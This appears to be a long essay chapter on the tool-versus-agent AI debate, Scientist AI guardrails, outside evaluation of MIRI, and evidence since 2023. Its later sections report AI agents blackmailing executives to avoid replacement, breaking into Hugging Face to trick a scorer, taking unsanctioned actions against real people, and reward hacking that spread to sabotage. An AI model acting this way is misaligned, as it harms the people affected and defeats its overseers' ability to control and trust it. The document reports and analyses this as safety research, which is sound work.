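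The extra guardrail protects well against accidents, as long as people leave it running. It protects much less against someone who has a complete copy of the system and removes the guardrail. The 2026 theorem covers neither deliberate misuse nor the safety of agents that people build around the Predictor.

Guardrails are also limited in what they can detect. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that any program that labels agents safe or unsafe and always finishes must mislabel at least one agent. Like Moser and colleagues' proof about self-improvement, the proof uses an agent that runs the check on itself and then does the opposite of what the result implies. The paper argues that restricting the check to a few kinds of agent only moves the problem to deciding which agents qualify.

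A guardrail can still be useful if it is cautious enough to reject doubtful cases, as with self-improvement. Scientist AI would also estimate the risk of particular actions, which is a narrower task than certifying everything an agent might do. But the guardrail would sometimes block useful work, which would tempt its owners to raise the limit on acceptable risk.

### Answers that affect the world

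Scientist AI also has to deal with predictions that come true because people react to them. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking it to predict what would happen in a world where it does not exist or has no influence. The 2026 design treats releasing an answer as an action and uses the Predictor to forecast the consequences. If several answers would each prove correct once released, separate code chooses among them by a published rule, such as preferring the answer with the lowest risk of harm.

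This is an improvement on letting a network choose, because people can inspect the rule. But whoever writes the rule still decides which futures the system will help bring about, and has to specify what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition of harm that could withstand determined attempts to exploit it would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think the guardrail can work with an imperfect definition, since it only has to block actions.

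### The cost of considering every theory

No computer can average over every theory. There are about 2.5 × 10^30 possible theories of up to 100 bits, the length of about 12 characters of plain text. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 80 trillion years to check them all.

Scientist AI would therefore use a neural network to estimate the average directly, or sample a small number of explanations. Sampling can miss the theory that matters. If the system draws 10 theories at random according to their weights, it has a 35% chance of missing the one about old pumps, which has a weight of 0.1. With 50 draws, the chance falls to about 0.5%. But a theory with a weight of only 0.02 would push the estimated risk over the hospital's limit if it made harm certain, and 50 draws would miss it 36% of the time. A good Explainer would search for dangerous theories deliberately,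 but the system would then have to correct for the bias this introduces.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the system should leave a margin for error and refuse to answer when it is too uncertain. If its estimates are nearly always within 0.004 of the ideal ones, the hospital can block anything above 0.006 and still keep to its limit of 0.01. To set that margin, the hospital has to know how large the errors are, but the 2026 paper leaves measuring them to future work.

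## The case that comparing approaches is the specialists' job

Self-improving agents, tools and Scientist AI all have faults that are easy to miss in a short description. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser thought this was a reason to have specialists, whose work would include finding out which design is safest. A Friendly AI team could study the question for years and then recommend a tool.

Yudkowsky noticed that in 2011 Karnofsky thought skills in Friendly AI would be useless if the best AI was a tool, and that Tallinn didn't seem to dispute this. Yudkowsky disputed it strongly in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*.

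### What a Friendly AI programmer does

Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI programmer" for a specialist who can read the mathematics of a proposed AI and say what the AI would do in the real world. His main example was AIXI, whose formula ranks policies by the total reward they would earn. Suppose a user presses a button to give AIXI a point on each day that its work pleases her, and honest work would please her on 60 of the next 100 days. Honest work would then earn 60 points, while seizing the button would earn 100. The formula has no penalty for seizing the button, so it ranks that policy higher.

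The formula is also flawed because it treats every possible world as a program that receives AIXI's actions and sends back observations, so AIXI's own computer is never part of the world it predicts. AIXI might drop an anvil on that computer because it can't represent that the anvil would end its calculations.

Yudkowsky also expected a Friendly AI programmer to notice when a decision rule invites blackmail. Suppose an agent always takes the cheaper option, and somebody threatens to do £1,000 of damage unless it pays £100. The agent pays, but anyone who knows its rule can make the same threat again, so it would do better with a rule that makes threats unprofitable.

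These are good examples of mathematics exposing faults that an English description would hide. But they depend on AIXI having an exact definition, which is unusual. The equations of a large neural network describe how it calculates, but most of its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that training produces, and nobody can read those the way Yudkowsky read AIXI.

### Why a tool would need the same people

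Yudkowsky compared Karnofsky's assumption to thinking that someone who uses machine learning to sell oranges couldn't use it to sell bananas. Whether the AI acts or only displays plans, somebody has to give it a predictive model of the world and make sure it can find the user in that model. If the AI never modified itself, Yudkowsky would care less about hiring people with experience in reflective mathematics, such as the work on Löb's theorem, but he would otherwise recruit almost the same team.

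A reader took Yudkowsky to imply that the team could also reuse much of the institute's existing work, and Yudkowsky endorsed that summary. People who are good at finding faults in one design will probably be good at finding them in another, but it is harder to accept that much of the work would carry over, because a theorem about approving successors is of little use for a program that has no successors.

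Yudkowsky also distrusted intuition because it had led intelligent people to so many different answers. The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought the obvious solution was to merge humans with AI, while the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber thought it was to build AIs that value a certain kind of complexity in what they observe. The leading AI textbook covered the risks in three and a half pages without proposing tool AI. Yudkowsky used these examples mainly to explain why the institute had not discussed Karnofsky's idea earlier.

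The list does show that feeling sure of a solution is poor evidence that it is right. But several of the people on it were experts in AI, so it also shows that experts disagreed. One commenter added that the researchers Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins both considered tool AI the most likely approach.

### Four things to judge

Yudkowsky thought that anyone who decides to build a planning oracle should first understand four things:

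- How much riskier is a program that modifies itself than one that doesn't?
- How does the risk change when the AI makes plans for a person to carry out, and so has to think about how that person thinks, instead of planning its own actions?
- How much safety does a person add by approving each action?
- Can people directly design algorithms that model, predict and plan better than the human brain does?

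The last question affects the others. If nobody can design such algorithms directly, self-improvement may be the only way to build a very capable tool, and in that case a safe, fixed planner isn't an option.

The answers also depend on each other. A hospital manager's approval may add a lot of safety to a plan to open evening clinics, but almost none to a plan to install 10,000 lines of new code that she can't read. A single estimate of how much safety approval adds would be misleading in both cases.

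Yudkowsky had thought a good deal about what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion, but he admitted that he had made little progress in stating it precisely. His argument therefore supports doing the research more than it supports trusting the people who had done it so far.

### Could an AI make the choice?

Yudkowsky thought the conversation with Tallinn also implied that a "philosophical AI" might make these specialists unnecessary. Such an AI would start from a person's confused ideas about ethics or decision-making and work out better ones. Its owners could then ask it which AI to build.

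He based his reply on that possibility. He called the problem "FAI-complete", meaning that anyone who solved it would have solved Friendly AI too, since they could then ask for the design. He didn't call it impossible, because human philosophers do this kind of work, but he saw no clear way to write a program and know that it would get the answers right.

He compared it with Deep Blue, whose programmers could not predict its moves but knew what winning at chess meant and understood how the program searched for a win. Nobody has an equally clear description of success for a problem like anthropic reasoning, which concerns what people can infer from their own existence as observers. The AI's makers would need to understand the problem well to know whether to believe its answer.

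This is a strong objection to letting an AI settle the question alone. It counts less against an AI that suggests arguments for people to check, or finds faults in a design they have written. The objection also applies to human specialists, whose answers to philosophical questions are just as hard to check.

### A need that does not depend on one forecast

Karnofsky complained in 2012 that the institute's picture of the future was too specific to be likely. Muehlhauser replied that the case for specialists requires only a few general claims: that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they won't necessarily do what people want, and that research can improve the chances that they will. He concluded that people should begin the research now, because it might take a long time.

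He said this did not depend on an intelligence explosion. Computers might become powerful enough for general AI long before anyone works out how to program it. Once somebody did, people could copy the program onto existing machines, and the number of these AIs might go from one to 10 billion as fast as software can spread. Muehlhauser also said that a Friendly AI team would study which kinds of research were likely to become obsolete, so it wouldn't have to bet on one forecast.

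His argument makes the need for some expertise much more probable than any detailed prediction. But such a general claim is little help in deciding who should receive the money or what they should study first.

### Karnofsky's three missions

Karnofsky made a similar point in the comments under Muehlhauser's reply. He thought the institute could have any of three missions:

- It could assemble a team to build a Friendly AI itself.
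- It could develop a theory of how to give an AI a safe goal without trial and error, for another team to use.
- It could try to reduce the risks of AI by whatever works, which might include both of the above.

He accepted that many of his criticisms had less force if the mission was to do whatever works, but he thought a broad mission requires more evidence that the organisation is exceptional. If a charity promises only a theory of safe goals, donors can find out who else works on that, compare qualifications and ask what it produced this year. They have much less to check when a charity promises to reduce risk in general and currently spends its time building a community, so they have to rely on the quality of the people.

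Muehlhauser had offered three achievements as evidence: Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, the institute's annual conference, and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which had attracted mathematicians and computer scientists. Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but did not think they were enough. He also wanted to compare the institute with every charity that asks for donations, while Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser seemed to him to think it only had to compare well with others working on AI risk.

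The institute's broad mission didn't answer Karnofsky's complaint about tool AI. He thought that in practice the institute promoted one approach, proving a goal safe before running the AI, and that this was more dangerous than ordinary software development. If so, its advice would make matters worse. Muehlhauser had argued that the objection to Friendly AI depended on tool AI being safer. Karnofsky disagreed, because there might be other safer approaches the institute hadn't thought of, including some that only future tools would make possible.

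Muehlhauser thought the two of them were talking past each other. But he had conceded that the institute had mostly built a movement, because until very recently it had lacked the money and people to start a Friendly AI team. So in 2012 there was hardly any record of specialists comparing designs, and donors had to judge a plan to create such specialists.

Wei Dai asked Karnofsky what achievements would qualify an organisation for the broadest mission, and how likely such an organisation was to appear within five or ten years if the institute's donors saved their money instead. If no organisation could meet Karnofsky's standard without first receiving money, applying it strictly would leave the work undone.

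### How can an outsider judge the experts?

Yudkowsky's argument seems circular. If people need special training to judge AI designs, they also need it to judge whether somebody else has learned to judge them. Yudkowsky agreed that working out who knows something you don't is a problem. He compared it to Karnofsky's own position as a charity evaluator telling donors that they should learn about marginal utility before they give.

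The comparison is weaker than it looks. A donor who doubts Karnofsky about marginal utility can ask any economist, but in 2012 there was no such profession for Friendly AI, and some readers missed having one. One said his opinion shifted with each plausible point, like that of an ordinary voter watching a political debate. Another said that without the technical background he could only go by presentation and style.

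An outsider could judge the experts by what they have achieved elsewhere. Karnofsky thought success was the best evidence of rationality. Muehlhauser replied that psychologists had found rationality to be only a weak predictor of success. Even if Karnofsky was right, a talent for running a business doesn't show that someone can find a fault in AIXI.

Yudkowsky suggested a better test, though he meant it as a challenge to designers. If somebody specified a design precisely enough, he would show a neutral judge how its mathematics would go wrong. He preferred a neutral judge because most designers replied that they had meant something else. Hutter was the exception and, according to Yudkowsky, agreed after some discussion that AIXI would kill its users and seize its reward button.

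Demonstrations like this partly break the circle, because understanding a fault that someone has pointed out is much easier than finding it. They help less when the expert approves a design, because an outsider who can confirm that a fault exists still can't confirm that there are no others. It therefore takes outsiders longer to learn to trust specialists who recommend a design than specialists who warn against one, and choosing between a tool and an agent eventually requires a recommendation.

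### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) said that he now took the risks of advanced AI much more seriously. He gave a longer account in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. Karnofsky was the executive director of Open Philanthropy, a funder that had grown out of GiveWell.

He wrote that he had at first felt unqualified to judge the institute's ideas, so he relied on other people's judgment. He believed any topic this important would have a community of recognised experts. Since almost none of them endorsed the institute, he inferred that they had strong arguments against it but weren't bothering to state them. His best guess in 2012 was that these arguments concerned the difference between tools and agents.

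His view changed slowly. In January 2014 he still told Muehlhauser and colleagues that he thought existential risks, which could permanently end humanity's prospects, were generally very unlikely. But after moving to San Francisco in 2013, he had begun to meet more AI researchers. He found that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, without concrete reasons to dismiss it.

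Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared later in 2014. Karnofsky thought its message was very similar to the institute's and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it received a lot of favourable attention, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that giving an AI the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms convincing, and a conference in early 2015 persuaded him that the strong hidden arguments did not exist.

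He concluded that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" and that nobody clearly qualified as an expert. He knew of no one who had clearly thought more about the problem than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that the world lacked such specialists, but it doesn't mean that MIRI had become competent to choose a design.

Karnofsky also became less confident in tool AI, partly because he had not seen any AI researcher use the distinction between tools and agents to criticise *Superintelligence*. This seems weak evidence, since he had just learned that most researchers had hardly thought about the subject. He had read too much into their silence about the institute in 2012, and he may have been making the same mistake about their silence on tools.

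His technical reason was better. He had learned more about deep learning, which trains large neural networks, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for outcomes. It now seemed to him that an effective agent might be much easier and faster to build than an effective tool, and that either one would be very hard to understand. In 2012 he had known that both of these things were possible but had thought them unlikely. He still thought the tool approach had some potential.

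He did not think he had kept his old views out of stubbornness or faulty logic, though he said he had no good way to check. He wrote that other people had educated themselves better than he had with similar effort. In future he would be slower to treat a lack of expert endorsements as evidence that an argument was wrong.

### How a funder tried to judge MIRI

MIRI (2016) announced a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy on 6 September, the day Karnofsky's post appeared. It was the largest grant MIRI had received. Deciding on it was a practical attempt to judge the experts from outside, and Open Philanthropy described the process in detail:

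1. MIRI chose five of its best recent results, mostly by newer staff, as the funder had asked.
2. Two of four technical advisers reviewed each of the four written papers. The advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei.
3. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student supplied outside reviews of those papers.
4. Daniel Dewey, who managed grants on AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research programme and why it might matter.
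5. The staff and advisers met for a day to compare their impressions.

The reviewers found most of the work technically difficult but unimpressive, although one paper stood out. The advisers thought an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce about as much in one to three years. They strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

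Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years. It still gave $500,000, partly because it doubted its own assessment. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about such problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic about it. Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with describing the problem of AI values early and in detail.

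MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not the research was good. If MIRI was right, the reviewers' reaction was weak evidence. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 25% chance that some research is very valuable, and expects a reviewer to be unimpressed 80% of the time if it is and 95% of the time if it isn't. One unimpressed review lowers the chance only to about 22%, while an enthusiastic one raises it to about 57%.

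In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, largely because of one enthusiastic review. The reviewer, whom the machine learning community considered outstanding, had praised MIRI's work on logical induction, which is about how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions.

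Relying on somebody with a reputation in a neighbouring field is a reasonable way to avoid the circularity, but it has limits. A machine learning researcher can confirm that the mathematics is good without knowing whether it will make AI safer. A funder that keeps looking will also tend to find a reviewer who admires the research eventually. On the figures above, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten independent reviewers would be enthusiastic even if the research was not valuable.

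None of this tested whether MIRI could compare approaches, which Yudkowsky had said was the specialists' job. Four of the five results dealt with uncertainty about logic, and the fifth with programs that reason about themselves. MIRI classified all five as work on designing reliable agents, which partly supports Karnofsky's complaint that it favoured one approach. But in May 2016 MIRI had announced a second research programme, on systems developed from existing machine learning.

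In February 2019, MIRI received a further grant of $2,652,500 over two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. Open Philanthropy saw the arguments for and against supporting MIRI much as it had before.

### Karnofsky at Anthropic

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, according to the funder, which is now called Coefficient Giving. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He told Wiblin that he would like the world to develop AI more slowly, but that some ways of reducing the risk are available only to companies competing at the front of the field. He also pointed out that he is married to Anthropic's president, so people would not see him as neutral no matter where he worked.

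In the same interview he said that people no longer had to be theoretical mathematicians or policy specialists to work on AI safety. Many projects now have measurable results, so people can tell whether they have solved a problem. For example, a company can hire people to try to trick its AI into helping with a weapon and count how often they succeed. An outsider can understand that count without deciding which experts to trust. Nobody can run a similar test on a design for superintelligence that exists only on paper.

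Measurement has also proved harder than Karnofsky expected. In 2023 he helped develop the idea that companies should publish policies listing the protections they would need before building more capable AI. Anthropic adopted one, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2025 the company introduced stronger protections because it could no longer show convincingly that its AI posed little risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that, despite more than nine months of work and a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high either.

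Anthropic (2026) released a new version of the policy that month, partly to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Karnofsky led the new version's development. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July includes sections on external review and on how to select the reviewers. Since the policy is voluntary, Anthropic itself writes the rules for choosing the experts who judge its work.

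## Whether capable systems have stayed tools

Since 2012, companies have built AI systems general enough to test some of the predictions in the dispute. Karnofsky wrote that a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work", while Yudkowsky thought it far from obvious that anyone would build AGI that way. Companies went on to build text predictors that became agents in stages, which neither writer had described.

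### From predicting text to taking actions

A large language model starts as a neural network that predicts text. Developers show it an enormous amount of writing and adjust it to give higher probabilities to the words that actually come next. The penalty for each word is

−ln P(word | preceding text)

If the next word is "pulse" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, the penalty is 1.61. Raising the probability to 0.5 cuts the penalty to 0.69. Developers call this stage pretraining and the result a base model.

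A base model doesn't reliably answer questions. If a hospital manager types "How can we cut waiting times?", it may continue with more questions, because such questions often appear in lists. Developers therefore train it further on example conversations and then reward the answers that human raters prefer. This produces a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and a manager who only reads its answers is using it as a tool.

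The next stage is reinforcement learning on tasks. The model attempts the same maths problem or programming task many times, and an automatic checker rewards correct answers or code that passes its tests.

After all this training the model still only produces text. A surrounding program, which developers call a scaffold, turns the text into actions. At the hospital it might work like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model the manager's request and a list of tools, such as searching the booking system or sending an email.
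2. The model writes an instruction to use one of the tools.
3. The scaffold carries out the instruction and adds the result to the text.
4. It sends the longer text back to the model and repeats the process until the model finishes or reaches a limit.

This is close to the master program that Tallinn described in 2011.

| Stage | What developers do | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Reward accurate prediction of text | Most of the knowledge, and the ability to imitate people who have goals |
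| Training on conversations | Show good answers and reward those that raters prefer | A fairly stable, helpful character |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks | Reward correct results | Skill at long tasks, and habits that earn the reward |
| Scaffold | Supply tools and run the loop | The ability to act and respond to the results |

Bengio and colleagues define an agent as having intelligence, goals and the ability to act. Intelligence comes mostly from the first stage and the ability to act from the last, but it is harder to say when goals appear. The manager supplies one in her request, but the model may also imitate a character who has goals, or acquire a preference from either kind of reward. The source of a goal matters because the hospital can take away the model's tools by switching off the scaffold, but this would not remove a preference inside the network.

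### How people scored the debate in 2023

In April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (West, 2023) asked readers how well each side's predictions had held up. JP Addison thought both sides had been "fairly wrong". A single system could do far more than he thought Karnofsky's side would have predicted, but these systems hardly acted like agents, which surprised him because he had expected such general ability to require agency. When he reread Karnofsky's post, he found that it mostly argued that AI need not be an agent, and the systems of 2023 seemed to support that.

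Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that language models predict humans, and humans are agents. Microsoft's chatbot Sydney had already tried to talk users out of shutting it down. Addison replied that testers had to coax GPT-4 into taking even simple steps on its own.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thought developers were clearly heading towards the agents that MIRI had worried about. He said he would count himself very wrong if, in five years, the leading systems still basically completed text, could not take long series of actions without people and could not learn as they worked, unless a coordinated slowdown was part of the reason. Another reader, RobertM, thought the distinction between tools and agents hardly mattered for safety. He argued that any system that plans better than people must be aiming at something, and that users had already shown they would give systems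 the means to act if developers didn't.

*Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, on LessWrong, drew other answers to the same question. One commenter credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing generative AI, but thought the writer Gwern Branwen was ultimately proving right. Gwern had predicted that agents would be more capable and valuable than tools, and companies were already rushing to build agents.

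Another commenter addressed an example from the institute's side of the argument. Nate Soares had illustrated the difficulty of choosing a goal with Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because its only goal is a full cauldron. The commenter pointed out that a robot running a language model would very probably fill the cauldron and stop, because the model has learned from people's writing what they mean by such a request. Understanding the user was the first of the four hard abilities on Yudkowsky's 2012 list, and for everyday requests it has turned out to be much easier than the broom example implied.

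### Longer tasks since 2023

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, measures how difficult a task an AI agent can complete without help. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying people to do it. It then gives a model a scaffold, runs it six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

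P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *k* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If *h* is two hours and *k* is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-4's time horizon at 3.5 minutes and that of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. METR later corrected a mistake that had raised the figures for recent models by up to about a quarter, but the increase is still nearly fiftyfold. In May 2026, it estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that horizons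 had doubled about every seven months since 2019, mainly because models had become more reliable and better at recovering from mistakes. An agent needs both to keep working in a loop.

A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a skilled person who is new to the project about 16 hours. Agents usually finish much faster, so the figure doesn't mean that they can work alone for that long. It also doesn't mean that an agent can replace someone for two working days, because the comparison is with a newcomer and the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents do worse on messier work. Horizons measure how well a system carries out a task that somebody sets, so a system could have a very long horizon without pursuing any goal beyond it.

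Still, these results settle part of the 2023 argument. Agents now take long series of actions on their own. Kokotajlo had said he would be very wrong if this didn't happen, and it happened about 18 months before his deadline.

Karnofsky predicted the early systems well but the later ones badly. Very general systems began as programs that displayed text and weren't designed to pursue a goal. He expected people to extend a tool's autonomy slowly, one kind of task at a time, but companies released agents for general use within a few years. The institute's picture was also wrong, since nobody wrote a utility function for these agents and most of them keep the same trained network while they work. They act without changing their own program, so they match neither Karnofsky's tool nor the self-improving agent.

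### Agents that exceeded their instructions

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes experiments from 2025 that tested whether 16 models from several developers, acting as agents, would harm their owners to protect themselves or their goals. Each model played an email assistant at a fictional company and could send messages without approval. In the main scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that day and that he was hiding an affair.

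The researchers varied whether the model faced replacement and whether the company's plans conflicted with a goal in the model's instructions. When both conditions were present, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and GPT-4o in 15%. Llama 4 Maverick never did so with that prompt. No model misbehaved when neither condition was present, but either one alone was enough to cause harmful behaviour in some models. The runs with only the threat of replacement matter most here, because nobody had given those models a goal to protect.

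The percentages don't estimate how often this would happen in a real office. The researchers had deliberately made blackmail look like the only way to succeed, and Anthropic knew of no real cases at the time. But the models may not have just been playing along with a test, since in a separate experiment Claude misbehaved more often when it had stated that the situation was real.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was running the agents on hacking exercises and meant each one to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines over 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 records of their actions and written reasoning.

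The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Many had been given an exercise that couldn't be solved in the intended way, and their instructions clearly ruled out any other way. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. This failure differs from the broom's because these agents knew the limits.

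The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the records, which sometimes led to errors. They also didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found a similar problem in its own tests that month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of hacking exercises with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code, but a human reviewer rejected it.

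If the remaining nine runs all involved Mythos 5, it misbehaved in about 21% of its 43 runs. That rate is hard to generalise from, because most of the actions came from one agent, and others reused accounts that an earlier agent left behind. AISI thinks the agents were trying to complete the exercise. A faulty prompt made some exercises look impossible within the rules, but other agents went beyond their remit even with the instructions they needed. AISI doesn't know when the agents understood that they were affecting real people.

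In both incidents the agents adopted harmful means to a goal that somebody had set, much as Omohundro predicted in 2008. The incidents are weaker evidence that agents acquire new goals of their own. In the Hugging Face case, however, some agents risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the others, which is odd for an agent that pursues only its own score. A researcher suggested that training in which agents learned to cooperate could have caused this.

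### Where did the goals come from?

Companies had trained all these systems to complete tasks and then given them tools. The incidents therefore show that people turn tool AI into agents and that such agents can cause harm, but not that a text predictor would have become an agent if nobody had trained it to act.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic later considered three explanations for Claude's blackmail in *Teaching Claude Why*. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the rest of the training might have generalised badly, or the safety training might have left a gap that Claude filled with what it had learned in pretraining. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Most of the safety training had used ordinary conversations without tools, so Claude may have treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like an AI in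 science fiction.

They tested this by training a base model on invented stories in which AIs behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail, but the model misbehaved much less afterwards. Training on a larger collection that also explained Claude's principles reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Claude also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Further reinforcement learning did not undo the improvements, which counts against the idea that task training was the main cause. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also found that changing the pretraining text improved the behaviour of both base models and finished ones.

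These results are a problem for both sides of the 2012 dispute. If Kutasov and colleagues are right, some goal-seeking behaviour was already in the predictor before anyone rewarded it for completing tasks, so a tool builder can't assume that a system has no goals just because nobody gave it any. But the behaviour imitated fictional AIs, and different stories changed it, so it is poor evidence that intelligence itself leads to goals.

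Every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the blackmail test, according to The Next Web (2026). Part of that improvement may be limited to situations like the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on similar scenarios, and Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic later found worrying behaviour in other simulated workplaces.

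Other evidence points to task training. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which models learned to exploit loopholes in programming tasks. They then misbehaved more widely, even sabotaging safety research, though nobody had rewarded the sabotage. The paper also mentions two models that made coercive threats when they faced neither replacement nor a conflict of goals, so self-protection can't explain every case.

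### Measuring the effect of task training

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed one model, OLMo-3, through its later training. Its developers had published many intermediate versions, and the researchers gave each one the same 76 written scenarios. Another AI judged whether the model's answers showed behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, deceiving people or making copies of itself.

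| Version of the model | Answers showing such behaviour |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on preferred answers | 38.2% |
| Early in reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| At the end of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

The last figure is not the highest, which suggests that rewarding results does not always strengthen these tendencies. A larger version of OLMo-3 also ended lower than it began, falling from 35.5% to 22.4%. However, the models only wrote answers and had no tools. A second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at the peak, so the size of the early rise is uncertain. The reinforcement learning also used tasks with answers that a program could check, as in maths and coding, where a model gains little by avoiding shutdown. Long tasks in an open environment might have a different effect.

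Researchers also disagree about how much reinforcement learning can add to a base model. As *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) explains, the training starts from the base model and keeps the result close to it. A common way to do this is to maximise

E[reward] − β × KL(new model, starting model)

KL measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the base model's, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that change. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the best solution multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β), or about 55 when β is 0.25. A strategy that the base model used successfully in 10% of attempts would rise to 86%, while one that it used successfully once in a million attempts would rise only to about once in 18,000.

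On this account, training mostly amplifies what pretraining produced, including any scheming the model has learned to imitate. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) cites several studies that support this view and proves that, in the worst case, improving much on the base model may take exponentially many rewarded attempts. But the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) also describes work in which long training with periodic resets led models to strategies absent from the base model. If that is common, developers can't rule out a dangerous strategy by showing that the base model never uses it.

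### What would settle the question

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measured how fully models use their abilities to pursue a given goal. The models ranked in roughly the same order on four tasks, and even with encouragement they fell well short of using their full abilities. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model, but measuring finished models can't reveal which stage of training produced it.

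A better experiment would start with one base model and make several copies. One copy would learn only to predict text, another would also learn from examples how to use tools, and a third would receive rewards for completing tasks. Researchers would then run all three in the same scaffold, with and without an assigned goal, and repeat the experiment with a base model that had never read stories about scheming AIs. Several results would be informative:

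- If the copy without rewards pursued the same unrequested goal across many unrelated prompts, and larger models did so more, that would be strong evidence that agency arises unbidden.
- If such behaviour appeared only after rewards for completing tasks, and grew with more of them, developers could avoid much of it by training differently.
- If it disappeared along with the stories, imitation would be the best explanation.

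The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to find out whether particular reinforcement learning runs rewarded the Hugging Face agents' misbehaviour, and whether the misbehaviour emerged suddenly. The researchers would have to examine the agents' actual training, which would require deep access to a company's records.

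The comparison between copies is also difficult in practice. A base model may fail to act because it can't use the tools, and researchers would learn nothing about its goals from that failure. METR left GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 out of its latest estimates partly because they would have needed a substantially different scaffold. Teaching the base model to use tools would solve this problem but would also be a first step in training it to act. Researchers could avoid this by testing a pure predictor without tools and checking whether its forecasts lean towards particular outcomes when people will read them.

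## What human approval of each plan achieves

Wherever an AI's goals come from, its owners can require a person to approve each plan before the AI carries it out. Yudkowsky thought the most important thing for anyone choosing tool AI to understand was what this approval achieves, though he couldn't yet say precisely what that was. A simple calculation gives part of the answer.

### A model of the reviewer

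Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 plans, of which 10 are harmful. A reviewer catches 90% of the harmful plans and rejects 5% of the good ones.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful plans | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Good plans | About 940 | About 50 | 990 |

Harmful plans fall from 1% of all proposals to about 0.11% of the approved ones. In general, let *h* be the harmful share of proposals, *c* the share of harmful plans the reviewer catches, and *r* the share of good plans she wrongly rejects. The harmful share of approved plans is then

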